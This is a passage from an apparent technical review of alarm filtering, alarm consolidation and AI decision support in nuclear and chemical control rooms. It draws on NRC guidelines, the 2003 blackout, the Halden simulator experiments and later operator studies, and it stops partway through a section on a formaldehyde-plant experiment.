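A language model can turn the text of alarm messages into a short summary, such as "Feedwater pump A has tripped, the standby pump has started, and the level in steam generator 2 is still falling." This might give a crew the overview that Bye thinks language models could help with. The last clause is valuable because it shows that the automatic response has not solved the problem. A model could also omit that clause, or add a cause that none of the alarms supports. Sentences are also slower to scan than a panel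 of lit tiles, and the summary goes out of date whenever a new alarm arrives.

People may trust a group of alarms more than they should. McDonald and colleagues, whose experiments NRC describes, told students that a particular alarm had a 50 per cent chance of being true, but the students' confidence in it rose roughly in step with the number of other alarms lit. This tendency helps when the alarms share a cause but otherwise misleads. The students knew nothing about the process behind the alarms, so trained operators may well be less susceptible. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful with alarm consolidation, which presents several alarms as one.

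The oldest kind of consolidation is a shared alarm such as "pump trouble", which any of several faults can set off, leaving the operator to find out which one it was. The NRC accepts shared alarms for the same fault on duplicate pumps, or for several faults that call for the same action. It advises against them when the faults differ in importance, or when they need different actions and the operator cannot readily see which one has occurred. The same test would be useful for an AI summary. If two alarms in a group lead to different procedures, the summary saves the operator no work unless it also shows which alarm came on.

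### Removing, hiding or moving an alarm

Designers can choose among three ways to handle alarms that the software ranks as less important. Filtering, in the strict sense, removes an alarm so that operators cannot call it up at all. Suppression keeps it off the main display but available on request. Dynamic prioritisation shows every alarm but moves the minor ones to a separate list or gives them another colour, and it updates the ranking as plant conditions change.

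Removing alarms gives the cleanest display and takes no effort from the operator, as long as the rules are right. If they are wrong, the information is gone. Even correct rules can remove useful alarms, because operators use minor ones to check that events are unfolding as expected. After a reactor trip, an experienced operator expects certain alarms and may become suspicious if one is missing, but cannot make that check if all of them have been removed.

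Suppressed alarms remain available, but to see one, an operator has to suspect that something is missing, open another display, find the alarm and return to the task. When there is no time to do this, suppression is in practice little different from removal. Roth and O'Hara watched five crews train on a new system with 254 message windows, each of which showed only its most important alarm and used a symbol to show that others were waiting behind it. NRC reports that when many messages were waiting, some operators said they had no time to go back and look at them.

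Dynamic prioritisation keeps every alarm available, so the operator does not have to wonder whether one has been hidden. However, the minor alarms are still a distraction, and the operator has to finish the sorting by eye. Someone in a hurry may also read the wrong list. Operators in the Halden alarm experiment preferred suppression for these reasons, although an earlier Japanese study found the opposite preference.

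Suppression seems the best default for time-critical work, mainly because operators can still retrieve an alarm that the filter hid by mistake. This helps much less if retrieval takes several steps, or if the main display doesn't show that alarms are waiting.

### Four failures that cost time

The most obvious failure is that the software hides an alarm the operator needs. If it has suppressed the alarm, the delay lasts until someone thinks to look for it, but if it has removed the alarm, the crew must work out the same fact from the instruments. In a tube rupture, a rule that hides alarms that are normal after a reactor trip helps a great deal, unless a mistake in the rule also hides the radiation alarm.

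A group message can also name the wrong cause, or only one of two. In the harder Halden exercise, a broken steam pipe masked the tube rupture. A message naming the pipe break would have been true and explained most of the alarms, but it would also have given the crew a reason to stop looking for another cause. A wrong or incomplete message can delay the crew longer than a hidden alarm, because they first have to give up an explanation that seems to fit.

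A consolidated message can also be correct but late. Delaying an alarm by a few seconds to filter out electrical noise rarely matters. A classifier may need longer, because several causes can produce the same alarms early in an event, and its confidence increases as more alarms arrive. Its designer has to trade speed against confidence. If the display withholds the individual alarms until the classifier produces a diagnosis, operators have that much less time to act. Showing the individual alarms immediately and adding the diagnosis later avoids most of that loss, but does less to reduce the number of alarms operators see.

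In the last case, the processor stops working and nobody notices, because an empty alarm list looks the same whether the plant is healthy or the software has frozen. Unlike the other three failures, which affect particular alarms, this one affects all of them and lasts until someone discovers it some other way.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio left 50 million people without electricity. Control-room operators at FirstEnergy, a power company there, relied on software that raised an alarm when a line disconnected or a reading crossed its limit. Shortly after 14:14, the software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data overflowed the memory set aside for it. The rest of the control system kept collecting mostly valid readings, but the operators received no further alarms.

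US and Canadian investigators pieced together what followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company, AEP, phones about a line that has briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and its programs move to a backup, including the stalled alarm software |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
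| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Computer staff finish restarting the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third does the same |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |

Almost an hour and a half passed between the last alarm and that conversation. The operators had other evidence, because AEP called more than once, as did other grid operators and FirstEnergy's own field staff. But these reports contradicted a display that showed no trouble, and the operator who took AEP's first call dismissed it. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched the readings by hand. That would have been slow, particularly while both servers were down, when a new screen could take up to 59 seconds to appear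 instead of the usual one to three.

The computer staff knew from automatic pages that the servers had failed, but they did not tell the control room. After the restart, they checked that the computer and its programs were running and assumed everything was working, without asking the operators whether alarms were coming in. The control system could not warn of a failure in its own alarms.

Alarms at MISO, the regional coordinator, did register equipment trips on FirstEnergy's network, but they named the circuit breaker, a kind of large switch, and not the line it served. Operators had to look up which line that was, and they missed the alarms.

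According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the US-Canadian task force laid much of the blame on FirstEnergy, where the broken alarm left operators unaware of the three lost lines. In its final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American grid-reliability organisation NERC objected to treating the software as a cause. It traced the blackout to decisions and omissions by people and organisations, including the failure to keep trees clear of the lines. Both accounts can be right, because the software did not bring down the lines, but without the alarm operators lost time in which they might have contained the damage.

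### How often three needed alarms all get through

If an operator needs three alarms to choose the right action, and the software has an independent 1 per cent chance of hiding each one, all three appear in about 97 per cent of events (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). In the other 3 per cent, the software hides at least one alarm the operator needs, so the error rate for the task is about three times the rate for a single alarm.

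It is optimistic to assume that alarms are hidden independently of one another. One error in identifying the plant's state can hide every alarm that depends on that state, and a classifier that was not trained on an event may misclassify all of its alarms together. At Palo Verde in 1993, one automatic signal cut off a group of radiation monitors. Such shared failures are most likely in rare events that neither the engineers nor the training data covered.

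In this made-up example, 98 per cent of events are familiar and the rest are unfamiliar. The software hides 1 per cent of needed alarms in familiar events and 30 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Within each kind of event, whether it hides one needed alarm doesn't affect the chance that it hides another.

| Kind of event | Chance of hiding each alarm | At least one of three hidden | All three hidden |
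|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (98% of events) | 1% | 3.0% | 0.0001% |
| Unfamiliar (2% of events) | 30% | 66% | 2.7% |
| All events together | 1.6% | 4.2% | 0.05% |

A designer who tested only familiar events would expect to lose an alarm in 3 per cent of cases, but the true figure across all events is 4.2 per cent. Nearly a third of the losses fall in the 2 per cent of events that operators have practised least, and in those events the crew is more likely than not to miss something it needs.

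The last column matters if any one of the three alarms would have been enough to guide the crew correctly. The designer would expect to lose all three once in a million events, but with unfamiliar events included, it happens about once in 1,850. For a given average error rate, correlation somewhat lowers the chance of losing at least one alarm, because the misses are concentrated in fewer events. The harm comes from a higher error rate in unfamiliar events and from losing the backup alarms along with the first.

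### What the NRC's guidelines ask for

NUREG-0700, the NRC's guidelines on displays and alarms, addresses most of these failures. O'Hara and colleagues wrote the current version, Revision 3, which the NRC published in July 2020. NRC staff use the guidelines to review control-room designs, but they are not law, and a designer may propose another way to reach the same result.

Under the guidelines, a designer should remove an alarm completely only after showing that it has no current use to the crew in monitoring, diagnosing, deciding, following procedures or responding to alarms. An example is a low-pressure alarm for a system that is out of service. The system should suppress, rather than remove, redundant alarms, minor alarms and alarms that result from a known cause, and operators should be able to retrieve them without a complicated search. The designer should also make sure operators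 know that these alarms exist even though the display does not show them.

Some rules limit how much work operators must do to retrieve alarm information. Operators should never have to scroll or turn a page to see a high-priority alarm, even in the worst credible conditions. If the system stops minor alarms from flashing during a flood, it should restore the flashing once operators have dealt with the important alarms, without their having to remember to request it. Operators should be able to see which fault triggered a shared alarm, and the alarm should flash again if a second fault occurs while the first is still present. Otherwise, the crew could miss the second fault because they had already acknowledged the alarm.

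The NRC sets no target for how many alarms the software should remove, because no research supports one. It asks designers to evaluate the reduction with operators, including in situations that set off many alarms at once. The 2000 report also recommends validating the whole system in real-time simulation, assessing the accuracy, timing and usefulness of what operators see. A supplier's claim to remove 80 per cent of alarms is therefore weak evidence that the software helps operators, since it may also remove an alarm they need.

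Under the guidelines, operators should also be able to check the processing by viewing the data that went into it, for example when alarms seem to contradict one another, and the methods should not be too complex for operators to understand the results. A written rule can meet these requirements fairly easily, because the display can show the rule and the readings that triggered it. The display can also show a classifier's inputs, but they do not explain why it chose one event over another. A language-model summary could link each statement to the alarms behind it, which would help an operator catch an invented cause. To catch an omission, the operator would also need to see a list of the alarms that the summary left out.

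The 2000 report has the more specific rules on silent failures. No single failure should disable a large number of alarms or any individual alarm important to safety. Operators should be able to test all essential parts of the system, including the processing logic, unless it tests itself continuously. Simple tests normally take place once a shift. If the system or a major part of it fails, operators should learn of it promptly. NRC had reason to insist on this, because in past incidents alarms had been out of order for long periods without the operators knowing.

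The traditional test button does not satisfy these rules. It lights the lamps to reveal burnt-out bulbs, but it does not test the processing that decides when a lamp should light. FirstEnergy's computer staff left the same gap when they checked the system after the restart. They confirmed that the programs were running, but not that the system was delivering alarms.

EPRI's *Advanced Control Room Alarm System* (2005), a specification from the US power industry's research institute, calls for a way to test the alarm system from end to end. Feeding in a test signal where a sensor would connect, and checking that an alarm appears on the operator's screen, would have exposed the stalled software in Ohio. The specification also calls for part of the system to run on equipment qualified for accident conditions, so that some alarms survive if the rest fails. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded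 Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions on Operator Performance* (2025), which sets out the research behind another part of the guidelines, describes detecting degraded digital systems as a growing concern as control rooms become fully digital.

An end-to-end test can only partly check learned software. Running a simulated pump trip every morning can confirm that a classifier is working and recognises a pump trip. The classifier may still misidentify an event absent from its training data, and no alarm-system test will report that as a fault, because no part of the system has failed.

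## What experiments with reduced alarms found

Even a filter that hides nothing important saves no time if operators would have found the right alarm anyway. Researchers have tested operators with reduced alarms since the early 1980s and measured much smaller benefits than the cuts in alarm numbers would suggest. The most thorough of the nuclear experiments took place in the Halden simulator.

### Six crews and eight alarm systems

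NRC's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (November 2000) describes the experiment. Twelve professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear station in Finland, with an average of about ten years of control-room experience, worked in six crews, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The simulator modelled their own plant, but most had hardly used the simulator's screens before, so each crew first had a day of instruction and at least two days of practice.

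Earlier experiments had often changed several features of an alarm system at once, which made it hard to tell which one mattered. The Halden researchers varied three features separately:

- **Display.** Crews saw about 1,400 alarms as tiles in fixed positions, or a smaller set of tiles with message lists (the "mixed" display), or alarms built into diagrams of the plant, also with lists.
- **Processing.** The software showed every alarm, or removed nuisance alarms, which left about half, or removed redundant alarms as well, which left about a quarter.
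- **Availability.** The software either suppressed the minor alarms or moved them to a separate list that stayed in view.

Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers chose eight. Each crew handled one simple and one complex event with each combination, for 16 runs per crew and 96 in all. The simple events included a turbine trip, and the complex ones included a tube rupture and a small leak of reactor coolant.

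The researchers did not report how long crews took to detect a fault, diagnose it or act. They compared plant readings with the values that ideal use of the procedures would have produced. An expert also checked the crew's actions against a weighted list prepared in advance, which gave a task score out of 100. The researchers measured situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next) by stopping each event three times, blanking the screens and asking questions about the plant. The operators also rated their own workload.

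All the crews detected the faults and handled them effectively. The plant readings did not differ significantly between any of the alarm systems. The task scores did vary with the amount of alarm processing, but not in the expected way.

| Alarms shown | Average task score, mixed display | Average task score, tiles only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78 | 79 |
| About half | 68 | 79 |
| About a quarter | 76 | Not tested |

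With the mixed display, crews did worst when the software had halved the alarms, and about as well with a quarter of the alarms as with all of them. If fewer alarms helped, scores should have risen steadily down the table. NRC calls the result puzzling. The dip may well be due to chance, since it did not appear with the tiles and the researchers ran many statistical tests with a lenient threshold of 10 per cent.

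The report's summary also gives too little attention to how situation awareness changed during the events. Early on, operators had better situation awareness when the software suppressed minor alarms than when it listed them separately, with average scores of 0.71 and 0.62. Late in the events, the averages were 0.57 with suppression and 0.70 with the separate list. NRC found no clear reason for the early advantage, and it inferred from the other measures that operators had not lost track of anything critical. That may be right, but a crew that understands the plant's condition less well late in an event is poorly prepared for another failure, and the experiment did not test this systematically.

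All 12 operators ranked the unprocessed alarms last, and ten preferred the largest cut because it made important alarms easier to find. The operators also reported that decision-making in complex events was less difficult with the largest cut. Yet several said they mainly noticed the effect after the disturbance, when fewer nuisance alarms were left on the screens. Their preferences are therefore weak evidence of how much the processing helped while the crew had to act.

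The operators also did not identify any important information that the software had removed. The evidence for this is fairly good for the separate lists, where they could see the demoted alarms and found nothing they needed. It is weaker for suppression, because a busy operator can easily fail to notice that an alarm is missing. One operator said that he wanted the maximum reduction only if the logic was 100 per cent correct.

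### Why performance barely changed

The researchers considered whether their methods had hidden a real effect, but rejected this because they had varied the features separately, used 16 different events and measured performance in several ways. They concluded that the effects really were small because all the alarm systems were well designed, the control room offered plenty of other information, and the operators changed how they gathered information when an alarm display stopped being useful.

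The first reason is plausible because the designs followed the NRC's guidelines and the researchers revised them after a pilot study. Even the unprocessed alarms were colour-coded by priority, so operators could pick out the important ones without a filter. The study therefore compared good alarm systems with more or fewer alarms, and a plant with a bad alarm system might gain more from processing.

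The operators' comments also give some support to the other two reasons. Many stopped reading the message lists when alarms came in quickly and looked at the tiles instead. One said that as soon as he recognised a disturbance, he left the alarm system and worked from the process displays. If operators stop reading a list once it grows long, shortening it cannot save them much time. A trial described in Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* likewise found that how well a display worked could depend on how operators approached responding to alarms.

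Still, these comments were collected afterwards, and the experiment did not test the explanation directly. The operators wore eye trackers in a quarter of the events, which could have shown when they turned away from the alarms, but the reported measures include no eye-tracking results. NRC suggested two better tests. One was to run the events with no alarm system or with only the alarm system, and the other was to repeat part of the study in a conventional control room. If the explanation is correct, alarm reduction should help more in an old control room with little other information than in a modern digital one. That would be a drawback for AI filtering, which is easier to install in a modern control room.

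The small number of crews is a more basic problem. In complex events with the mixed display, crews averaged 80.5 points with all the alarms and 80.2 when the software suppressed three quarters of them. Scores varied so much from crew to crew that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about 20 points in either direction, if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. The same crews produced both sets, so a crew-by-crew comparison might narrow the interval somewhat. Even so, the data are consistent with either a substantial benefit or a substantial harm from suppressing alarms.

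A study that finds no difference between two alarm systems has therefore not shown that they are equivalent. To show that, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. For a time-critical action, a difference of one or two minutes might matter, and the Halden experiment did not report results in minutes. The pauses for questions would also have complicated any timing, since each gave the operators three minutes to think while nothing in the plant changed.

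Finally, the researchers did not make the filter fail, and no run required the crew to recover an alarm that it had wrongly hidden. Engineers who knew the plant had written the filter's rules. The results therefore apply to rules that work, and do not show how long a crew would need to recover when the rules fail. They also cannot be applied to a learned filter, because its errors may occur where no engineer would expect them.

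### Experiments that timed operators

Several other teams did measure time. NRC reviews the earlier ones, and their results do not point in one direction.

At Halden in the 1980s, Baker and colleagues tested seven two-person crews in 12 simulated events. Their filter removed about half the alarms, and operators could not call up the removed alarms. The filter had little effect on performance. Crews detected 81 per cent of faults that came early in an event but only 51 per cent of those that came late, amid many other alarms, and the filter did not improve detection of the late faults. NRC cautions that the experiment changed the display style along with the filtering, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

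Mitsubishi had better results with the Japanese system that colours causes and consequences differently. Nine crews of three experienced operators used it in events with one or more faults. They identified the first fault no sooner than with an ordinary alarm system, but they detected a second fault significantly faster in three of four events and took control action significantly faster in two of four. The researchers thought the colours kept crews from fixating on the first fault. The system ranked alarms and kept them all in view, and its results are the best evidence from the nuclear experiments that alarm processing can help operators act sooner.

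An EPRI experiment by Fink and colleagues, published in 1992, found a similar result for detection. Fifteen licensed operators looked for "maverick" alarms, which do not normally appear after a reactor trip. When software suppressed the alarms that do normally appear, operators missed half as many mavericks as with ordinary tiles. However, the simulator reproduced only the alarm system, so they did not have to run a plant at the same time. EPRI Journal mentions a later project in which EPRI tested ways to prioritise and filter alarms, and names missed alarms, late detection and extra workload as the problems to solve. None of these is a measure of how long operators take to act.

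In the most useful recent experiment, reported in *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant alone. One of the four groups had the basic alarm system, and another had the same system with non-critical alarms filtered out. The other two groups also had on-screen procedures, and one of these had AI advice as well. Comparing the first two groups, which had 22 and 23 participants in the analysis, isolates the effect of the filter.

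Each participant faced three faults. Two made the pressure in a tank fall and raised few alarms. In the third, the reactor began to overheat during an alarm flood, and the participant had to keep its temperature down for 18 minutes, by which time a field operator was expected to have repaired the cooling.

| Result with filtered alarms, compared with all alarms | First tank fault | Second tank fault | Overheating reactor, alarm flood |
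|---|---|---|---|
| Time to switch the relevant control to manual | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Time to finish the key adjustment or switch to the backup supply | No clear difference | No clear difference | Not measured |
| Time before the participant lost control of the temperature | Not applicable | Not applicable | Longer, which is better |
| Share of participants who failed | No clear difference | No clear difference | Lower |

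The tank faults set off few alarms, so the filter had little to remove and the results for those faults are not surprising. In the flood, participants with the filter began to act no sooner, but they kept the reactor under control for longer and fewer of them let it overheat. Amazu and colleagues call the time before loss of control "response time", and at one point they describe the longer times as a drawback of the filter. By their own definition the longer times are a benefit, but a reader who took the label literally would conclude that the filter slowed operators down.

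The advantage is uncertain, though. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the two groups, so one or two would probably pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Seven did, which suggests that the filter had some effect, but the lower failure rate (p = 0.034) was the weakest of them. Another of the seven favoured the unfiltered display, because participants who saw all the alarms in the flood set the cooling closer to the value in the procedure. The participants were also students working alone, who may depend on the alarm display more than a trained crew does.

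In both the Mitsubishi and formaldehyde experiments, alarm processing helped operators later in a demanding event but did not speed up their first response. This would make sense if operators easily notice the first alarm but miss later ones. Baker's crews also missed late faults, but the filter did not help them, which contradicts this explanation. NRC suggests that the results may conflict because the experiments differed in the events, the alarm logic or how well the alarms fitted in with the other displays.

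The initial alarm rate probably matters too. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes tests in which students performed almost equally well at every rate from one to ten alarms in ten minutes, and clearly worse at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority then improved their performance by about 40 per cent. On these figures, halving the rate from 20 alarms to ten could help a good deal, but halving it again to five might not help at all.

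### A filter that learned from simulator runs

The Halden researchers have also built an alarm filter with machine learning, under contract to Idaho National Laboratory. Writing alarm rules for each plant state takes a lot of work, and they hoped software could learn the rules from simulator data. In *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5*, Langstrand, Nguyen and McDonald (2019) described a first version based on 11 simulator runs and judged it by how well it predicted alarms.

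A year later, *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5* (Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen, 2020) described an improved version. A neural network takes in ten seconds of data from 655 plant signals and predicts which of 751 alarms should be on in the state it has learned. The software compares this prediction with the alarms that are on and marks those the network did not predict as unexpected, so that the operator can concentrate on them.

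For the main test, the researchers trained the network on what happens when the reactor trips and emergency cooling starts for no good reason. They then ran a similar event caused by a leak from the reactor's cooling system. The software marked 36 of the 105 alarms as unexpected, including only seven of the first 50. Langstrand and colleagues report that these seven showed why the reactor had tripped.

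The software did less well in other runs. During a normal shutdown, it marked six routine alarms as unexpected. When the researchers added a broken steam pipe to that shutdown, it marked 46 new alarms as unexpected, which is still a lot to read. These problems at least add alarms to the operator's list, and the researchers say the software filtered out none of the faults they introduced, though they tested only a handful.

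Two former licensed operators of the plant that the simulator copies reviewed the work, and would not say whether the software had hidden the right alarms. They said that in the leak, after the first few alarms about falling pressure and water level, an operator would be watching the plant's readings, tripping the reactor by hand and moving to the emergency procedures, so the filter would not help much by then. It might help more with a relief valve stuck open, where one unexpected alarm could lead an operator straight to closing the valve behind it. Their account of the leak fits the explanation from the 2000 experiment, that operators turn from the alarms to the process displays once they know what is wrong.

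No crew used the filter under time pressure in these tests, so the software's cut from 105 alarms to 36 doesn't show how the filter affects crews' speed. Even 36 alarms may be too many. The original event lasted 10 to 15 minutes. If the version with the leak lasted as long, 36 alarms would mean 24 to 36 every ten minutes, which is above the rate at which the students' performance fell.

### From alarm count to completed action

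Companies that run process plants have also often had to judge alarm management by the number of alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* reported that alarm management had been shown to reduce the number of alarms and set better priorities, but that the belief that it improved operator and plant performance rested on "faith rather than proven results". These experiments measured different steps between a fault and the operator's action, and an improvement in one step may not lead to an improvement in the next.

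| Measure | What it records | Why it may improve without an earlier completed action |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm count | How many alarms the display shows | Operators may already have been ignoring the alarms that the software removed |
| Detection time | Time until someone notices the fault | The crew still has to find the cause |
| Diagnosis time | Time until the crew correctly identifies the cause | The crew still has to reach the right procedure and carry it out |
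| Time to first control action | Time until someone operates a relevant control | The first action may be wrong, or only one of several |
| Time to completed action | Time until the plant is in the required state | This is the time that must fit within the time available |

The alarm count is the easiest of these measures to get, because it can be obtained without operators. It is also the only one a designer can improve at will, by hiding more alarms. Removing every alarm would give the best possible count, zero, but the crew would then have to discover the fault from the instruments.

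The simple tube rupture at Halden suggests that even a perfect alarm display might save little time. The slowest crew identified the rupture within a minute but exceeded its time limit by almost a minute and a half. If a filter had revealed the rupture instantly and nothing else had changed, that crew would still have finished late.

There was more time to save in the harder version, where crews spent most of their time finding the right procedure. But they had no radiation readings, so there was no radiation alarm that a filter could have helped them notice sooner. To save that time, software would have needed to infer the rupture from other readings and alert the crew.

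## How AI advice changes the time an operator needs

An alarm filter leaves the diagnosis to the crew, while an AI advisory system offers a diagnosis, a procedure or an action. It could therefore shorten the stage where crews in the harder Halden exercise lost most of their time, but it also gives operators something new to read and judge. In the best-documented experiment, participants given good advice took their first action about three minutes sooner in two of three faults. But the participants were mostly students working alone, on faults the software was built to handle.

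### From sensor readings to the operator's check

An advisory system collects sensor readings, diagnoses the problem, chooses a response and displays it. The operator then checks the advice before acting. A bad reading can lead to a wrong diagnosis and then to a wrong recommendation, so the operator has to check every step the software took.

In *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype*, Thomas, Boring and colleagues (2013) described an early design for nuclear control rooms, which they built into a full-size simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. It was meant for upsets in which a crew could keep the reactor running by finding the fault quickly enough. If the crew was too slow, automatic protection would still shut the reactor down, so delay usually meant lost production. The 2013 version only simulated the links to the software that would check the sensors and diagnose the fault,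 so it showed how advice might look but not whether the diagnosis would be right.

One demonstration involves a leak in the system that adjusts the amount and chemistry of the reactor's cooling water. While the software is still diagnosing the problem, the display shows a warning and a countdown, which the designers call a "shot clock". Once the software identifies the leak, it suggests actions, and "Show Me" buttons take the operator to the right place on a piping diagram and in the procedure. The operator can work through the procedure on the screen or let the computer carry out a short sequence of steps. The display then confirms that the leak has stopped and suggests how to return to normal operation.

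In another demonstration, a pump stops and the software cannot identify the cause. It offers the procedure for the alarm, which leads the operator to start a different pump. Advice can be useful without a diagnosis, as it is in symptom-based procedures.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes software that makes its own diagnosis of faults in the simulated formaldehyde plant. The software uses a dynamic influence diagram, a network that links readings, possible faults, actions and the cost of accidents through probabilities. The network repeats for each of the next ten minutes, so the software can compare the likely results of different actions.

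To detect a fault, the software looks for readings that do not fit together. For two readings, e₁ and e₂, it calculates

conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) / P(e₁ and e₂)]

A result above zero means the readings occur together less often than they would by chance. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the automatic control of nitrogen flow is on 95 per cent of the time, the flow is low 5 per cent of the time, and both are true only 0.5 per cent of the time. The ratio is 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.005, or 9.5, so its logarithm is positive and the software flags a conflict. It then adds a possible fault, such as a failed valve control, and recalculates. If that fault is rare in general but likely given these readings, the result falls below zero and the software reports the fault.

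To choose a response, the software weighs the outcome of each action under each possible fault:

expected utility of action a = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | readings)

In this formula, h is a possible fault, P(h | readings) is its probability given the readings, and U(a, h) is the value of the outcome, with losses counted as negative. Suppose there is a 90 per cent probability that the control has failed and a 10 per cent probability that the nitrogen supply has failed. Setting the flow by hand has a value of 0 if the control has failed and −100 if the supply has. Switching to the backup supply has a value of −20 if the control has failed and −5 if the supply has. The software recommends setting the flow by hand because its expected value is −10, compared with −18.5 for switching. If the flow stays low and the probabilities shift to 20 and 80 per cent, the expected values become −80 and −8, and the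 software recommends switching.

In one of the plant's test faults, the software similarly first attributes the fault to the control, then checks again after ten seconds and identifies the supply as the cause. It recommends starting the backup, which takes two minutes, and lowering the pump speed in the meantime.

The influence diagram can recommend only a range, such as a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which learned by trial and reward (reinforcement learning), proposes an exact setting, such as 5.6. If that setting falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range. This safeguard can catch a bad setting but not a wrong diagnosis, because the second program starts from the fault the influence diagram identified.

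### Diagnosis, procedure or instruction

The same software could give only a diagnosis, name a procedure or tell the operator exactly what to do. More specific advice leaves the operator less work, but an operator who has skipped that work has less basis for judging the advice.

| Form of advice | Work it can shorten | Work it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of diagnoses | Thinking of possible causes | Comparing the candidates, then finding the procedure and the action |
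| Named procedure | Searching among many procedures | Checking that the plant meets the entry conditions, then working through the steps |
| Direct instruction | Finding the control and the right setting | Working out why the action is right and whether the procedure allows it |

A direct instruction can also hide how close the decision was. In the made-up nitrogen example, the software recommends setting the flow by hand whenever the probability of a control failure is above about 83 per cent. The operator would see the same instruction at 84 per cent as at 99 per cent. A ranked list would show the difference, but the operator would need time to read it.

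Aviation warning systems have moved from giving pilots information to giving them instructions. Thomas and colleagues explain that the first version of the Traffic Collision Avoidance System gave pilots only the height and path of nearby aircraft. The current version also gives instructions for avoiding a collision, such as climbing at a certain rate, and the systems on the two aircraft coordinate to avoid creating a new collision course. Another system warns of high ground, typically a minute before impact, and can instruct the pilot to pull up.

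Instructions suit collision warnings because there is no time for discussion, the danger is easy to define and few manoeuvres are possible. A disturbance in a nuclear plant usually allows more time, but it can have many causes with overlapping symptoms. The success of collision warnings is therefore a good argument for advice in general, but not for giving nuclear operators instructions without explanation.

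*Development of Operator Support System for the Abnormal Situations in NPPs* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that combines several forms of advice. The paper notes that the APR1400, a large Korean reactor design, has about a hundred abnormal operating procedures. The prototype lists the procedures that may fit, with a confidence level for each, the number of entry conditions the plant meets, and whether any urgent action is needed. If no procedure fits, it names the system that is behaving abnormally and suggests actions to restore it. The advice is therefore most specific when the operator has the least to check it against. Choi and colleagues expect the prototype to reduce workload and error, but they report no test with operators.

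### The time it takes to read an explanation

An explanation helps an operator judge the advice, but reading it takes time. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds. That is a small delay when the operator has 20 minutes to act, but it is a quarter of the time a pilot has after a typical terrain warning. Checking the explanation takes longer than reading it because the operator must find the instruments it mentions and often get a colleague to agree.

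Cho and Lee's prototype display shows alternative diagnoses and detailed reasons only when the operator asks for them, so there is less to read. This seems sensible, as long as an operator under pressure still has a reason to ask.

The design of an aid can affect how long an operator takes as much as the quality of its advice does. *Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* reports an experiment in which two groups used different diagnosis support systems. Both groups made about eight diagnosis attempts, but one took 563 seconds on average and the other took 477. Since the attempts were almost equal in number, most of the 86-second difference probably came from how long each aid took to use.

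An explanation can slow crews on average and still make the action more reliable if it helps them catch enough wrong recommendations. If it doesn't help them catch any, it only adds time. In the earlier illustrative time budget, crews with an adviser that was right 95 per cent of the time finished too late in 3.1 per cent of cases, compared with 2.6 per cent for crews without one. Suppose that reading and checking an explanation adds 45 seconds to every case but lets crews reject half of the wrong recommendations before acting on them. After rejecting one, they work as quickly as unaided crews. The average time rises by about 35 seconds, but late finishes fall to 2.6 per cent, the same as without the adviser. If crews caught all the wrong recommendations, they would finish late in only 1.3 per cent of cases.

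### Finding the right nuclear procedure

One of the few nuclear experiments to measure how much time advice saves took place in Taiwan. In *A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures*, Hsieh (2011) collected the symptoms associated with each abnormal procedure and wrote rules to match them to the plant's condition. The software used these rules to suggest the procedures most likely to apply. Participants looked for the right procedure with and without the suggestions, while Hsieh recorded their decision time, errors and self-rated workload.

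With the software, average decision time fell by about 25 per cent and accuracy rose by about 18 per cent. Participants overlooked things significantly less often and rated their workload significantly lower. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the later journal version of the study. It reports that errors fell by 25 per cent. It also reports that the participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators, who trained and passed a qualification test beforehand.

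The students became both faster and more accurate, so they did not simply trade accuracy for speed. This is good evidence that naming a procedure can help people who are still learning the job. But the percentages are hard to use in a safety analysis without the underlying values. An 18 per cent rise could take accuracy from 50 to 59 per cent or from 80 to 94 per cent, and a plant might accept the aid in only one of these cases.

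The experiment also timed a decision, not a completed safety action. If choosing a procedure takes four minutes of a 13-minute task, saving 25 per cent on that step saves one minute, or about 8 per cent of the task. The saving could be larger in a confusing event. In the harder Halden exercise, cutting the time crews took to reach the right procedure by 25 per cent would save about five minutes. However, those crews were working through required steps, so software that names the right procedure would save them time only if the rules let them go to it sooner.

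### Advice during faults in a chemical plant

The formaldehyde experiment measured actions as well as decisions. The previous section compared two of its groups to find the effect of filtering alarms. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared what appear to be the other two, with 48 volunteers, again mostly students. One group of 23 had procedures on a screen, and the other 25 had the same procedures plus a box with the software's suggestions. The timing results cover 21 people from each group.

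Each participant handled the same three faults. In the pressure-control fault, the automatic control of a tank's nitrogen flow failed and the participant had to set the flow by hand. In the nitrogen-supply fault, the participant had to switch to the backup supply and slow a pump while the backup started. The alarm flood occurred during the overheating fault.

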